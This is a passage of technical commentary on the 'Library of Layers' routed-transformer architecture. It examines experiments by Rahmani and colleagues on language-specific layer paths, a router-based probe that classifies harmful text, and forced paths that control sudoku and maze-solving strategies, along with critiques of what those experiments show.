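The model makes a discrete choice of layer, then scales that layer's change by a continuous weight. When the layer's probability is 0.6, the model applies 60% of the change that the layer would make. Tokens attend only within their window during these steps, and the window boundaries shift between steps so that information can spread across windows.

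Every window goes through the same number of layers, so paths can't differ merely in the amount of computation. This makes the design more informative than early exit or looping. But a window may be several sentences long, and the router receives only the text before it, so a path can't respond to the grammar of a particular sentence inside the window.

The flexibility seems to hurt performance only a little. A billion-parameter version performed about as well as ordinary transformers on most benchmarks, although a smaller version had a slightly higher training loss than a comparable mixture-of-experts model.

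### Paths for languages and harmful text

Rahmani and colleagues trained one model on equal amounts of text in ten languages. They recorded which layer the router chose at each step and reduced these choices to two dimensions for a chart. The languages formed reasonably distinct groups, and the router chose similar sequences of layers for those written in the Latin alphabet.

The similarity between Latin-script languages suggests that the router may be following characters or shared word pieces rather than deeper features of a language, but the chart can't separate these explanations. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* controls for word frequency. Its routers still separated function words from content words across 15 pairs of words with similar frequencies, so they weren't just separating common words from rare ones. A similar test for languages could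 use Serbian, which has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet. If the path stayed the same when only the alphabet changed, script would not be the explanation.

Another model learned from an equal mix of safe and harmful web text, without labels to distinguish them. Rahmani and colleagues then trained a linear probe to classify text as safe or harmful using the router's probabilities. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful example above a random safe one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

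| What the probe used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All router probabilities, averaged over a whole text | 0.95 |
| All router probabilities for one window | 0.92 |
| Only the winning layer's probability at each step | 0.88 |
| How often each layer won | 0.83 |
| The winning layer's probability at a single step | 0.82 |
| Router probabilities with shuffled labels | 0.50 |

The first two results come from held-out test data and the others from cross-validation on development data, so small differences between the two groups mean little. The shuffled labels rule out chance, but harmful and safe texts also differ in topic and vocabulary, so the router may be detecting those differences rather than harmfulness itself. The researchers also made the task easier by taking labels from an automatic classifier and using only texts with extreme scores.

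The winning layer's probability at a single step is enough to reach 0.82, so much of the signal is available without knowing the path. Like other routers, this one probably responds to many properties of the text at once, and the model may not use a property even if a probe can decode it.

### Forcing a path

The sudoku and maze experiments go further by intervening on the path. For sudoku, Rahmani and colleagues generated solutions with five strategies, such as looking for cells with only one possible digit, or guessing and backtracking. Each strategy had its own notation. A label before each solution identified its strategy, but only the router received the label.

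After training, they extracted a typical path for each strategy. They ran the model on held-out puzzles with the label present and, for each window and step, took the layer with the highest average probability. Then they replaced the label with a neutral filler, gave the model new puzzles and forced it to follow one of the five paths. A solution counted as a success only if every step was legal and followed the requested strategy's notation and rules, and the final grid was correct. The success rate was close to 100% for each strategy, about the same as when the model had the label and chose its own path.

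Different notations make this test easier, since a path might control mainly the format of the answer. The maze experiment removes that possibility because all five search algorithms produced the same kind of output, a list of visited cells, and differed only in the order of the visits. Breadth-first search, for example, explores all nearby cells before distant ones, while depth-first search follows one route until it has to turn back. The researchers kept only mazes in which all five algorithms gave different lists. As before, forcing a path produced the matching search nearly 100% of the time.

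Studies of soft layer weights rarely include a causal test this good. When removing a source makes a model worse, as in Javadov's study, the decline could have several causes. But a model is very unlikely to carry out a correct breadth-first search by accident, so the forced path must have supplied the information about which search to do.

The training setup makes this result less surprising, however. In both experiments, only the router received the strategy label. The path was the other layers' only source of information about how to begin a solution, so training had to make the path carry that information. The experiments show that a path can control a strategy when it is the only channel available, but not that a model given its instructions in the ordinary way would organize its strategies by path.

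It is also unclear how much of the path matters. After a few steps, the written solution usually reveals the strategy, and the model could continue it from the text alone. Switching to another path halfway through would test this. If the model kept to the original strategy, the later part of the path would have little control over the strategy.

The experiments also don't isolate the order of the layers. Each forced path fixed the weight $\alpha$ at every step, so two paths can differ in their weights and in which layers they contain, as well as in order. Running the same layers with the same weights in a different order would be a more direct test. Even if order turned out to be decisive, the path might select which algorithm the model uses rather than supply the sequence of operations that make up the algorithm. Researchers could test this by replacing one layer in a path and checking whether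 one identifiable operation changes, such as how the search backtracks.

Rahmani and colleagues didn't force the model to take particular paths in the language or harmfulness experiments. One could run English text along a typical Russian path. If predictions got much worse, that would mean the model depends on having a path suited to the text, but it wouldn't show whether script, vocabulary or grammar made the difference.

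### When depth no longer ranks the layers

None of the strategies is a level of abstraction. Breadth-first and depth-first search, for example, use the same information about a maze in a different order. So even if the path a model takes through its layers showed exactly which strategy it used, the path might still not show whether the model relied on form or meaning.

Library of Layers also removes the usual way of assigning levels, which is by a layer's position. In an ordinary transformer, layer 20 always comes after layer 10, so one can ask whether it holds more abstract information. In the path 1, 3, 1, the same layer comes both first and last. A center of gravity computed from the library's layer numbers would be meaningless, because the numbers are only names. If it were computed from step numbers instead, with each step counted equally, it would be 8.5 for every text in a 16-step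 model.

Some order can still emerge from training. In the billion-parameter model, most layers tended to run at neighboring steps, though a few ran across a wide range. But the model also learns separate adjustments for each step, so a layer doesn't do exactly the same thing at different steps. Labeling a layer by level would therefore require testing it at each step where it runs, and probably after different preceding layers. The labels might not apply to a second training run, since Rahmani and colleagues suspect that different random seeds lead the router to explore different paths.
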